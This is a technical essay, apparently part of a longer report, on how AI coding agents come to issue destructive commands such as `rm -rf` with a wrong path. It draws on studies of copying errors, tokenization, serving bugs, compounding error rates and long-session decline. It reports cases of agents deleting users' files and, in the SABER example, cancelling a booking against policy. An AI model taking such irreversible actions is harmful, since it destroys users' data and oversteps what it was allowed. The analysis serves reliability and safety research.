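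Repetition makes it harder to choose the right token, even when the task is simple. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to copy strings of letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they often wrote far too many or stopped early. The next letter in such a run is always the same, so the only difficulty is knowing when to stop. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites an extreme case in which Qwen3.5, given 300 identical characters, wrote 79,984 in one attempt and 224 in another.

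Guo and colleagues also proved that a network must fail at this task if its only information about position is an adjustment to how strongly it weighs earlier tokens, and that adjustment stops changing beyond a certain distance. Computers round numbers, so repeatedly adding the same small contribution eventually has no effect on the total. After that, one more letter doesn't change the scores for the next token at all. A network that correctly writes the last letter will therefore write another, and keep going until it runs out of room. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the method most current models use to encode position. But small RoPE models that the researchers trained also failed on long runs, including runs no longer than those in their training data.

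Shell commands contain short runs of this kind. In `rm -rf ../../../build`, each `../` moves up one folder, so a fourth would point the command at a different `build` folder. The experiments show a weakness that could affect such paths, but they don't show that it often does, because three repetitions are far easier to count than three hundred.

If the stopping decision caused an error, both options would have substantial probability, such as 0.8 for ending the command and 0.2 for continuing it. Once the model had continued, the argument that followed might look ordinary. Greedy decoding would prevent the error only if ending the command had the higher probability.

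### Copying errors in paths and names

An agent usually copies a path from the user's request or from the output of an earlier command, and leading models don't always copy exactly. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings that fitted easily within the models' limits. The tasks included reproducing a string made of two symbols and turning a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and on longer ones their accuracy often fell well below 50%.

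The researchers explain the failures by describing two ways a model could copy text. It could keep track of its position and retrieve, say, the 57th token of the original when it writes the 57th token of the copy. Or it could look at the last few tokens it has written, find the same tokens earlier in the context, and write whatever came next there. The second method works well until the same few tokens occur in two places with different continuations.

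To test this, Wen and colleagues built strings of length 1,000 by repeating a short block of 4 to 10 symbols and then changing some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetitions were left intact. The researchers also examined a small network they had trained to copy. On a string it got wrong, the network gave weight to the correct position and also to wrong positions nearby, spaced at regular intervals. A version of Qwen3-8B trained specifically to copy such strings still made errors.

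A server's disk often has the structure that causes trouble. Suppose an agent has listed these two folders:

`/srv/app/releases/2026-11-03/cache`

`/srv/app/releases/2026-11-08/cache`

The user wants the first path deleted. The two paths are identical up to the final digit of the date, so a model matching recent text finds two candidates for the next token. If it picks the wrong one, it can easily copy the rest of that path. This error is more dangerous than a random typo. A misspelt path usually doesn't exist, so `rm -rf` ignores it, but a path copied from the wrong line does exist, and `rm -rf` deletes it.

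Long random identifiers may be safer to copy than they look. Guo and colleagues found that models copy random text almost flawlessly, because a few random characters are enough to identify one place in the context. On this evidence, a 40-character code that appears once should be easier to copy than a date that differs from its neighbour by one digit.

These experiments used strings much longer and more repetitive than most paths, so their failure rates don't carry over to commands. But models can also miscopy ordinary text. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* cites a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the leading models studied, reproduced passages from contracts exactly only 56.03% of the time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points to the training objective, which minimises the average error per token and doesn't guarantee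 that any long string will be perfect, since one wrong digit in a path barely changes the average.

In a copying error, probability would be split between two tokens that both appear earlier in the context, at the point where the two paths diverge. The correct digit might have a probability of 0.97 and the wrong one 0.03, with the tokens on either side close to 1. If the wrong digit had the higher probability, greedy decoding would select it every time.

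### How the tokenizer changes the odds

People who mistype a command tend to hit a neighbouring key or press the space bar too soon. A language model chooses among tokens, and two commands that differ by one character can differ by one token or several. A tokenizer might split `rm *.o` into `rm`, ` *.` and `o`, but split `rm * .o` into `rm`, ` *`, ` .` and `o`. The model would then depart from the safe command by choosing ` *` instead of ` *.`, before writing the stray space. With a different vocabulary, both commands might start with `rm` and ` *`, and the model's choice of the next token would determine which command it wrote.

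*TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) compared the vocabularies of several models and found that even models from the same family often share less than half of their entries, as Llama 3 and Llama 4 do. The same typing error can therefore have very different probabilities in two models.

*TokDrift* also tested whether these divisions affect what models do with code. It applied 24 rewriting rules to Python and Java programs, all of which left the programs' behaviour unchanged. Six rules changed the style of names and eighteen added spaces where the language ignores them. Nine models then fixed, summarised or translated the original and rewritten programs, using greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of the nine, rewriting changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, in 6.09% of affected cases on average. Under one rule the figure reached 60%.

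In one example, the researchers added a space after the full stop in `.factorial`. This changed the tokens from `.factor` and `ial` to `.` and ` factorial`, and the model's translation of the program went from wrong to right. Gains and losses largely cancelled out, so any single rule changed the average accuracy across the nine models by less than three percentage points.

Li and colleagues changed only the text that models read, and they used languages in which, unlike in a shell, extra spaces don't change the meaning. Their results show that a harmless formatting difference can change what a model writes next, but not how often a model adds a harmful space to a command. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

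Tokenization determines which mistakes can come from sampling a single wrong token and how closely each one resembles text in the model's training data, but it doesn't cause the model to choose a wrong token by itself. A sign of its influence in a log would be a wrong token that starts with the same characters as the right one, such as ` *` instead of ` *.`, and whose probability changes when someone reformats the earlier text without changing its meaning.

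### Faults in the software that runs the model

The software can write the wrong token even when the model computes good probabilities. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September of that year. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The other two interfered with the choice of tokens.

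One source of wrong tokens was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code.

The other fault affected a step that finds the most probable tokens before one is drawn. To save time, the software used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, a bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips, made the method drop the most likely token. The fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

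In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the model ends the command after `plan/` with probability 0.999. If the software drops that option and rescales the rest, the model will always add another argument. The chance of `~/` rises from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, unless another filter removes it. Greedy decoding wouldn't prevent this, because it would select what was originally the second most likely token, which might be another project folder that the user wanted to keep.

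Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the postmortem quoted in Willison (2025). Claude can correct a wrong word later in an explanation, but a wrong path after `rm -rf` may delete files before Claude can correct it. The compiler bug was also hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

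ChatGPT produced nonsense in a similar failure on February 20, 2024. OpenAI (2024) found that calculations gave wrong results on certain arrangements of graphics chips, so the model chose slightly wrong tokens. Neither company's account mentions deleted files. Such a fault would also probably make a command fail before it did harm, since the shell rejects most nonsense.

Smaller numerical differences occur even when nothing is broken. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers,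 all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Fixing the order of the additions made all 1,000 answers the same.

These differences matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) found that changing the batch altered 11% of Qwen3-8B's answers to programming problems but made none of them wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it made 1.5% of the answers wrong. Rounding could therefore decide between two similar dates in a path if the model had scored them almost equally, but it couldn't plausibly make `~/` more likely than an ending with probability 0.999.

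Yamamoto and Matsuura also flipped single bits in the stored data that the model reads for every request, to imitate an attack on the server's memory. The resulting wrong answers looked like ordinary errors, so reading a faulty command may not show whether a hardware fault caused it.

The evidence in a log depends on where the software records the probabilities. If the software dropped the best token after the model had scored it, the log could show a different choice even though ending the command had a probability of 0.999. If the fault corrupted the scores, the log would show a high probability for the wrong token, and only recalculating the scores on a working server would reveal the error.

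### When a false belief makes the wrong token likely

If an agent's plan wrongly describes `~/data` as temporary, as in the earlier example, the model may give that path a probability of 0.98 in the deletion command. The software that draws the token then works correctly, and a second draw would probably give the same path.

False beliefs appear to be common among agents. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents and looked for the decisive error in each. False premises about the task or the computer triggered 30.7% of these errors, more than any other cause. Agents that adopted a false premise usually kept reasoning in line with it. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding runs, and linked such calls to agents' poor grasp of their environment. Hallucinated calls also occurred in 32.3% of the runs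 that solved their task, so many did no lasting damage. These figures don't measure how often commands are destructive, but they suggest that an investigator should consider a false belief before concluding that a deletion came from an unlucky draw.

A false belief can begin with a slip. Suppose the agent means to write in its plan that it will delete the release from November 3, but miscopies the date as November 8. The command that follows the plan will then contain the wrong date with high probability. An investigator who checked only the command would find a confident misjudgement, because the unlikely token is in the plan, perhaps thousands of tokens earlier.

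### What a log would need to record

To tell these causes apart, a log would need to record the exact tokens the model read and wrote, because the text alone doesn't always show how the tokenizer divided it. At each step, the log would also need to record the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives, before and after the software applied the temperature and any filters. It should cover the whole session, including the plan and the folder listings, and identify the model version and the server that ran it.

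The log also has to record what the shell received, because software may have introduced a wrong character after the model wrote the command. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from real sessions and found that Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of those that contained code, escape sequences or long text. All ten harnesses in the study altered at least one call. When judges relied on the usual record of calls and results, they blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures, although the software between the model and the program had caused more than half.

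With the saved context, an investigator could run further tests:

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover probability | Draw the token again many times with the same settings | The wrong token almost never returns |
| Stopping decision | State in the request exactly how many folders to delete | The chance of another argument falls sharply |
| Copying error | Rename the similar path elsewhere in the context | The wrong token changes to match the new name or becomes unlikely |
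| Tokenization | Change spacing that has no effect on the meaning | The probability of the wrong token changes markedly |
| Serving fault | Recompute the scores on a server known to work | The scores, or the token chosen from them, don't match the log |
| False belief | Correct the false statement before the command | The wrong path goes from likely to unlikely |

Outside investigators can run the last five tests most easily on models whose weights are public, but several companies may serve the same model with different software. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes benchmarks for separating defects in a model from faults in how a company runs it. One checks whether the model calls tools when it should and formats the calls correctly. Such tests can identify an unreliable server, but they can't reconstruct the random draw that produced a wrong token last month.

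No public report of an agent deleting files appears to include token probabilities. Without them, investigators have to compare how often each explanation would produce the same command. In the December deletion, again with invented numbers, a pure slip might produce the final `~/` once in ten million commands. Perhaps only one in 100,000 such commands is run in a project with a folder named `~`, but if the agent wrote `~/` in half of those cases, such folders would lead to the same deletion 50 times as often as slips. The probability of the single token after `plan/` would have been strong evidence for one explanation or the other.

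## How small error rates add up over many actions

An error that happens once in ten million commands is a negligible risk for any one command, but agents run millions of commands. The total risk depends on the error rate, the number of opportunities for error and the harm each error causes.

### The chance of at least one error

Suppose every step has the same small probability of error, ε. Each step goes right with probability 1 − ε, so if the steps are independent, all n go right with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

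P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

For small ε, the natural logarithm of 1 − ε is very close to −ε, which gives a simpler form:

P(at least one error) ≈ 1 − e^(−nε)

For a small error rate ε per step, the chance of at least one error in n steps depends almost entirely on nε, the average number of errors. When nε is far below 1, the chance is about nε. It reaches 63% at nε = 1 and 99% at nε = 5. If an agent makes an average of one error per ten million commands, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an error in 1,000 commands and a 63% chance in ten million.

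A step can be a token, a command or a whole task, as long as ε is the error rate for that unit. The formula requires only a constant hazard, meaning that the probability of failing at a step, given no earlier failure, is the same for every step. The steps don't have to be fully independent.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that autoregressive models are "doomed" because an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. A slide in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) defines e as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

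On the slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land. The redesign he prefers is a system that predicts how an action would change the world and uses that prediction to plan (Brown University, 2026). Before running a shell command, such a system would predict which files the command would delete.

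The algebra is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) attributes the dispute to two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the system can't recover from them. LeCun's definition of e includes the second assumption, because once an answer has left the set of correct answers, no later token can bring it back. A wrong word that the model corrects in the next sentence therefore doesn't count toward e. The rate of visibly wrong tokens may be much higher than e, and using that rate in the formula would make long outputs look less reliable than they are.

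The formula also gives the per-token error rate, e, if the success rate is known. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, e must be about seven in a million.

### Errors come in clusters

LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that it is a strong assumption to treat errors as independent, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) provides some evidence against this assumption. On arithmetic problems where the last digit of the answer doesn't depend on the other digits, models predicted it more accurately and more confidently when the digits before it were correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which one error leaves the model predicting every later token from corrupted text.

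For a given number of errors, more runs are error-free when the errors come in bursts than when they are independent. Suppose an agent averages one error per 1,000-token run. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs contain none. If they come in bursts of ten, there is one burst per ten runs on average, and about 90% of runs contain none. The clustering doesn't help in a run where the first error of a burst is a deletion.

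An agent's failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. The AI evaluation organisation METR has run agents several times on the same tasks, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of these runs by Nguyen and Fithian. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this figure would have been about 60%.

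Mixing easy and hard tasks can also distort estimates of the hazard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the compounding formula to whole tasks, assuming a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to complete them. Under that model, the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found they were a quarter to a sixth as long. Zhao proved that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce a gap of this size, so the gap doesn't show that the hazard changes during a task.

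### Only a few tokens may decide the outcome

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of ruining the answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead separate k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from the rest, which the nearby text largely determines:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

One measurement found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. If only those tokens can go wrong, each with probability 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has 90 tokens that can go wrong and is correct 91% of the time.

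On its own, this only slows the decline. If 9% of tokens are always key, an 11,000-token answer has about 1,000 of them, and its chance of being correct is back to 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler decline by assuming that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer's length, n, or stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions. This is a hypothesis. Their paper synthesises other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

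Other researchers have looked for decisive tokens directly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that exchanging one token for a likely alternative can significantly change the outcome of the text that follows. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, searched for such "forking" tokens using entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability at one position:

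H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

The sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. If two tokens have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the entropy is 0.008, and if they have 60% and 40%, it is 0.673.

The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of those positions and above 0.672 at a fifth. The high-entropy tokens included words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can turn the reasoning in a new direction. The low-entropy tokens included word endings and fragments of source code.

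Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program adjusts it according to whether its answers are right. They trained one version of each model on every token and another on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.7% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained on the high-entropy tokens, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. The high-entropy version scored 3.0 points higher for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

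Later papers question whether entropy identifies the right tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model can be undecided between "company" and "company's" when the choice doesn't matter. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues for also considering the probability of the token the software drew. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a model's overall entropy didn't consistently track how well it reasoned.

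In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how individual token choices affect a model's success. They interrupted Qwen3-8B-Base partway through its answers, tried several next tokens, and let the model continue from each to see how often it reached the right result. In correct answers, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total effect on success, and the top 20% accounted for 68%, leaving about a third of the effect to the other 80% of tokens.

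The training advantage also depended on the set-up. With Wang and colleagues' released script, the 20% rule scored higher on two AIME exams than a standard method that learns from every token. When *CreditFilter* applied the rule within that standard method's settings, it scored 74.1% on the 500-problem MATH500 set, compared with 83.0% for learning from every token. Choosing the top 20% within each answer, instead of across a batch of answers, raised the score to 82.5% and improved both AIME results. These comparisons come from single training runs.

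For destructive commands, the more important result is how *CreditFilter* breaks down a token's effect:

effect = C × κ, where C = 1 − Σ p_v²

C is the chance that two independent draws at the same position would give different tokens, and κ reflects how much the chance of success differs between those tokens. A very predictable token has a tiny C, so its effect is tiny even if the alternative would do a lot of damage. Such alternatives can be harmful. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature only at the low-entropy positions, the model could start to write nonsense.

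The stray tilde is an unlikely choice of this kind. If its probability is 0.1%, as in the earlier `rm -rf ./build` example, the entropy at that position is 0.008, which would put it in the more predictable half of Wang and colleagues' data, and C is about 0.002. A researcher can reasonably ignore that position on a mathematics problem, where the worst outcome is one wrong answer, but in a deletion command the tilde could erase someone's home directory. A small number of decisive tokens may explain why long answers often come out right, but looking for high entropy won't find every token that can wipe a disk.

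### Correction has to come before the command runs

An agent can also notice an error and repair it. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance of finishing n steps with no lasting error becomes:

P(no lasting error) = (1 − ε(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 0.1% of steps (ε = 0.001), recovering from 99% of those errors (r = 0.99) raises its chance of success over 1,000 steps from 37% to 99%. Agents have become better at recovering. METR reviewed 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by a later model, and found that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback.

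A successful `rm` normally prints nothing, and noticing the loss later doesn't bring the files back. The value of r therefore depends entirely on catching the error before the harness runs the command. The model might reconsider its plan, a program might inspect the command, or the user might refuse it. If none of these happens, r is zero, however good the agent is at fixing broken code. LeCun's assumption that an error is final fits such a command much better than it fits an essay, but the relevant n is smaller because it counts only the actions that nobody can undo.

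*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from customer service. A passenger asks to change a flight, but the airline's policy doesn't allow it, so the agent cancels the reservation. The passenger can object only after the cancellation has gone through.

The Amazon researchers studied agents on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline passenger or retail customer. They divided the agents' steps into mutating ones, such as cancelling a booking, and non-mutating ones, such as looking it up. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer steps of each type it had than a successful reference run. They then estimated how much each additional difference reduced the odds of success:

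| Model | Tasks | Reduction per mutating difference | Reduction per non-mutating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% (not significant) |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |

These are reductions in odds, not in probability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% leaves 0.16 to 1, or a success rate of about 14%.

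Part of the gap comes from how τ-Bench grades tasks. It compares the final database with the correct one, so an extra cancellation normally fails the task, while an extra lookup leaves the database unchanged. The step counts are also crude, since they treat a missing cancellation like an unnecessary one and don't change when the agent cancels the wrong booking instead of the right one. The study supports paying special attention to steps that change something, but its percentages don't measure how dangerous those steps are outside the benchmark.

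Mutating steps made up only 14–18% of the total, so checking all of them would interrupt the user about once in every six steps. The remedy that Cuadron and colleagues propose has three parts:

- Before a mutating step, a second model describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it.
- The second model also reminds the agent of the rules that apply to the action.
- To keep the conversation manageable, it summarises earlier blocks of text and brings back only the most relevant ones.

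The researchers tested this on a corrected version of τ-Bench, after finding wrong answers and many ambiguous instructions in the original. Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2% on airline tasks and from 66.9% to 77.7% on retail tasks. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5 improved by 3.1 points on airline tasks and 1.6 on retail, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points on airline tasks and lost 1.3 on retail.

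In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's score rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with reminders alone, to 68.7% with confirmation alone, and to 78.7% with both. On retail tasks, either measure alone worked slightly better than the two together.

A language model played the user in these tests, but a person might stop reading the requests, like the Antigravity user who described getting into the habit of clicking "approve". The plain-language description could expose a slip such as a trailing `~/` if it says that the command will delete the home directory. It would help less with `HOME=/tmp/t rm -rf "$HOME"` if the second model makes the same mistake about the shell and describes the target as a temporary folder.

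An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *SABER* (2026), tests coding agents in project folders that keep their state from one step to the next. It found that refusing unsafe requests isn't enough, because an agent also has to plan safely and choose operations that need as little access as possible.

### From error counts to expected loss

A mistyped option that makes a command fail and a stray path that deletes someone's photographs each count as one error. To compare them, multiply the probability of each error by its cost and add the results:

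expected loss = Σ p_i × c_i

Here p_i is the probability of error i, and c_i is the harm it causes. Unlike the formula for the chance of at least one error, this sum gives the right average even when errors cluster.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 deletions a year for each user, and one deletion in a million destroys something valuable. If the errors are independent, the risk grows with the number of users:

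| Who | Deletions per year | Expected losses per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| A company with 1,000 users | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| A million users | 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

A typical user could work for decades without losing anything, while the agent's developer would have almost three losses a day to investigate. OpenAI could therefore be right that the July 2026 deletions were extremely rare, even if it kept receiving reports of them. Making the agent ten times more reliable wouldn't reduce the number of losses if people also used it for ten times as many deletions.

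If each loss costs $1,000, the expected loss is $1 per user per year, or $1 million in total. Trivial errors can cost just as much overall. If one command in 100 fails because of a mistyped option and wastes ten cents' worth of time, a user who runs 1,000 commands a year also loses $1. There would be 10,000 of these failures for every destructive deletion, so the deletions would barely change an error count. Every user can absorb a dollar's worth of delays, but one user in a thousand bears the full $1,000 loss from a deletion.

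A few very expensive losses can make up most of the total cost. If one of the 1,000 losses is a company database worth $5 million, the expected total rises to about $6 million. A safeguard that prevented half of the ordinary losses but missed the database would reduce the number of incidents by almost half but the total cost by only about a twelfth.

The average error rate can also hide large differences between users. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a project that confuses the agent, perhaps because it contains a folder named `~`, and one deletion in 1,000 goes wrong there. No other users are affected. The average is still one error per million deletions, and the expected total is still 1,000 errors a year. But these errors would affect about 630 people, some more than once, and each user with such a project would have a 63% chance of a loss within the year.

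## Whether errors become more frequent late in a sequence

The compounding formula assumes that an agent is as likely to make an error at step 900 as at step 9. If so, a six-hour session is as risky as six one-hour sessions that do the same work. But if errors become more frequent as a session goes on, the long session is riskier, and periodically starting a new one would prevent some losses.

Whether errors become more frequent late in a sequence may depend on whether the sequence is a command, a response or a session, because these differ greatly in length. A command may contain a few dozen tokens and a session hundreds of thousands.

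### Within one command

No public study appears to have measured how often models go wrong at each position in a shell command. Errors could become more or less frequent as a command goes on. Later tokens are often easier to predict because the text before them leaves fewer options. For example, if a model has just seen a folder named `patches`, it is very likely to complete `rm -rf tests/ pat` with that name. But if a command contains many similar paths, later tokens also follow more text that the model could confuse with the path it is copying.

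The end of a deletion command is dangerous even if the error rate stays constant. In `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/`, wrongly stopping after `tests/` leaves two unwanted folders on the disk, while wrongly continuing after `plan/` deletes something the user wanted to keep. A model that makes both errors equally often does damage only with the second. The final position of `~/` in Claude Code's December 2025 command is therefore weak evidence that the model was getting worse as it wrote.

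Anyone with access to a model's probabilities could test this by asking it to delete one folder, then three, then ten, and comparing the probability of `~/` after the last correct folder in each case.

### Within one response

Longer answers contain more errors per step, at least in simple repetitive tasks. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. If the error rate per step were constant, doubling the length of an answer would square the chance of getting it entirely right. Accuracy fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and task. It dropped to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 positions, far below the models' length limits.

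The researchers describe the decline with this formula:

P(all N positions correct) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

Here β₀ is the error rate for a task of length one, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each added position. If α is 1, the rate is constant. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. At α = 1.01, going from 50 positions to 150 makes the error rate per position 2.7 times as high. Other formulas fit the data about as well, so the faster-than-exponential decline is better established than this equation.

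A model uses a mechanism called attention to set how much weight each earlier token gets. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest that small errors in these weights add up along the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The model would then do short tasks almost perfectly and fail quite suddenly on longer ones. Their formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely in one case. A formula that assumes errors are independent fitted poorly.

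Both studies compare long answers with short ones, so they don't show where in a long answer the errors occur. Errors could be more frequent in the last 50 letters of a 100-letter answer than in the first 50, or slightly more frequent across all 100 than in a shorter answer. Zhao separated these possibilities by giving Qwen3-8B the same calculation at two lengths. The model started with a number, multiplied it by the first entry in one list, added the first entry in another, and continued down the lists for either 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. Zhao ran each of 100 such calculations eight times at each length.

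Errors can become more likely at the same steps when the task is longer. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In another run of the experiment, which used the model's recommended settings, it failed in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of the short tasks and 13.4% of the long ones, counting only tasks with no errors before step 19.

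Errors also became more frequent as the long task went on. If the chance of an error were the same at every step, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In Zhao's first experiment, the success rate was about 50 percentage points below that prediction, so for at least some of the calculations, the second half was riskier than the first.

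The later steps weren't harder in themselves. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. Splitting the work also helped on Hou and colleagues' quantum-mechanics task, where the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers completely right rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three.

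The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the extra failures in Qwen3-8B's first 24 steps, although they added only 144 tokens. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the extra failures.

At this scale, the error rate rises in long, repetitive calculations, even for models that reason before they answer. A script that deletes 200 similarly named folders has much in common with such a calculation. These experiments provide little evidence about ordinary responses that contain one short command, which are much less similar.

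### Across a session of many actions

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on long sessions, in which models were asked to keep a running total. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to the total. The task left out almost everything that makes an agent's work difficult, since the model didn't have to plan (the experimenters chose every word) or know anything that wasn't in the prompt. Any errors therefore came from carrying out the plan, as slips do, although a wrong total isn't always caused by sampling a wrong token by chance.

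The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no errors so far, which can only fall. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest addition is correct, regardless of earlier errors. For example, if the total should be 33 but the model writes 35, and it then adds a word worth 10 and writes 45, the second turn counts as correct. Under a constant error rate, turn accuracy would stay level even as task accuracy fell.

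The experiment tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered without reasoning first. The five largest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate compounding over many turns couldn't fully explain the failures.

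The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when the experimenters supplied each value and the models only had to add it to a running total. It declined much faster when the models also had to look up the value.

#### Long-context decline and self-conditioning

A model could perform worse in later turns for two reasons. One is long-context decline, where performance drops as the context gets longer, whatever the text contains. The other is self-conditioning, where the model's own earlier errors in the context make it perform worse. A model learns to predict what is likely to come next, and a record full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

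In an ordinary run, the context gets longer and collects errors at the same time. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, a chosen fraction of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer was correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. The histories all had the same number of turns and the same format, so if accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong answers rose, the cause was self-conditioning.

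Both effects appeared. Larger models were more accurate in long contexts, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But these three also became less accurate as the experimenters added errors to the history, so size didn't remove self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer did remove the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing a pattern. They also suggest that the models approached each turn more independently because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns.

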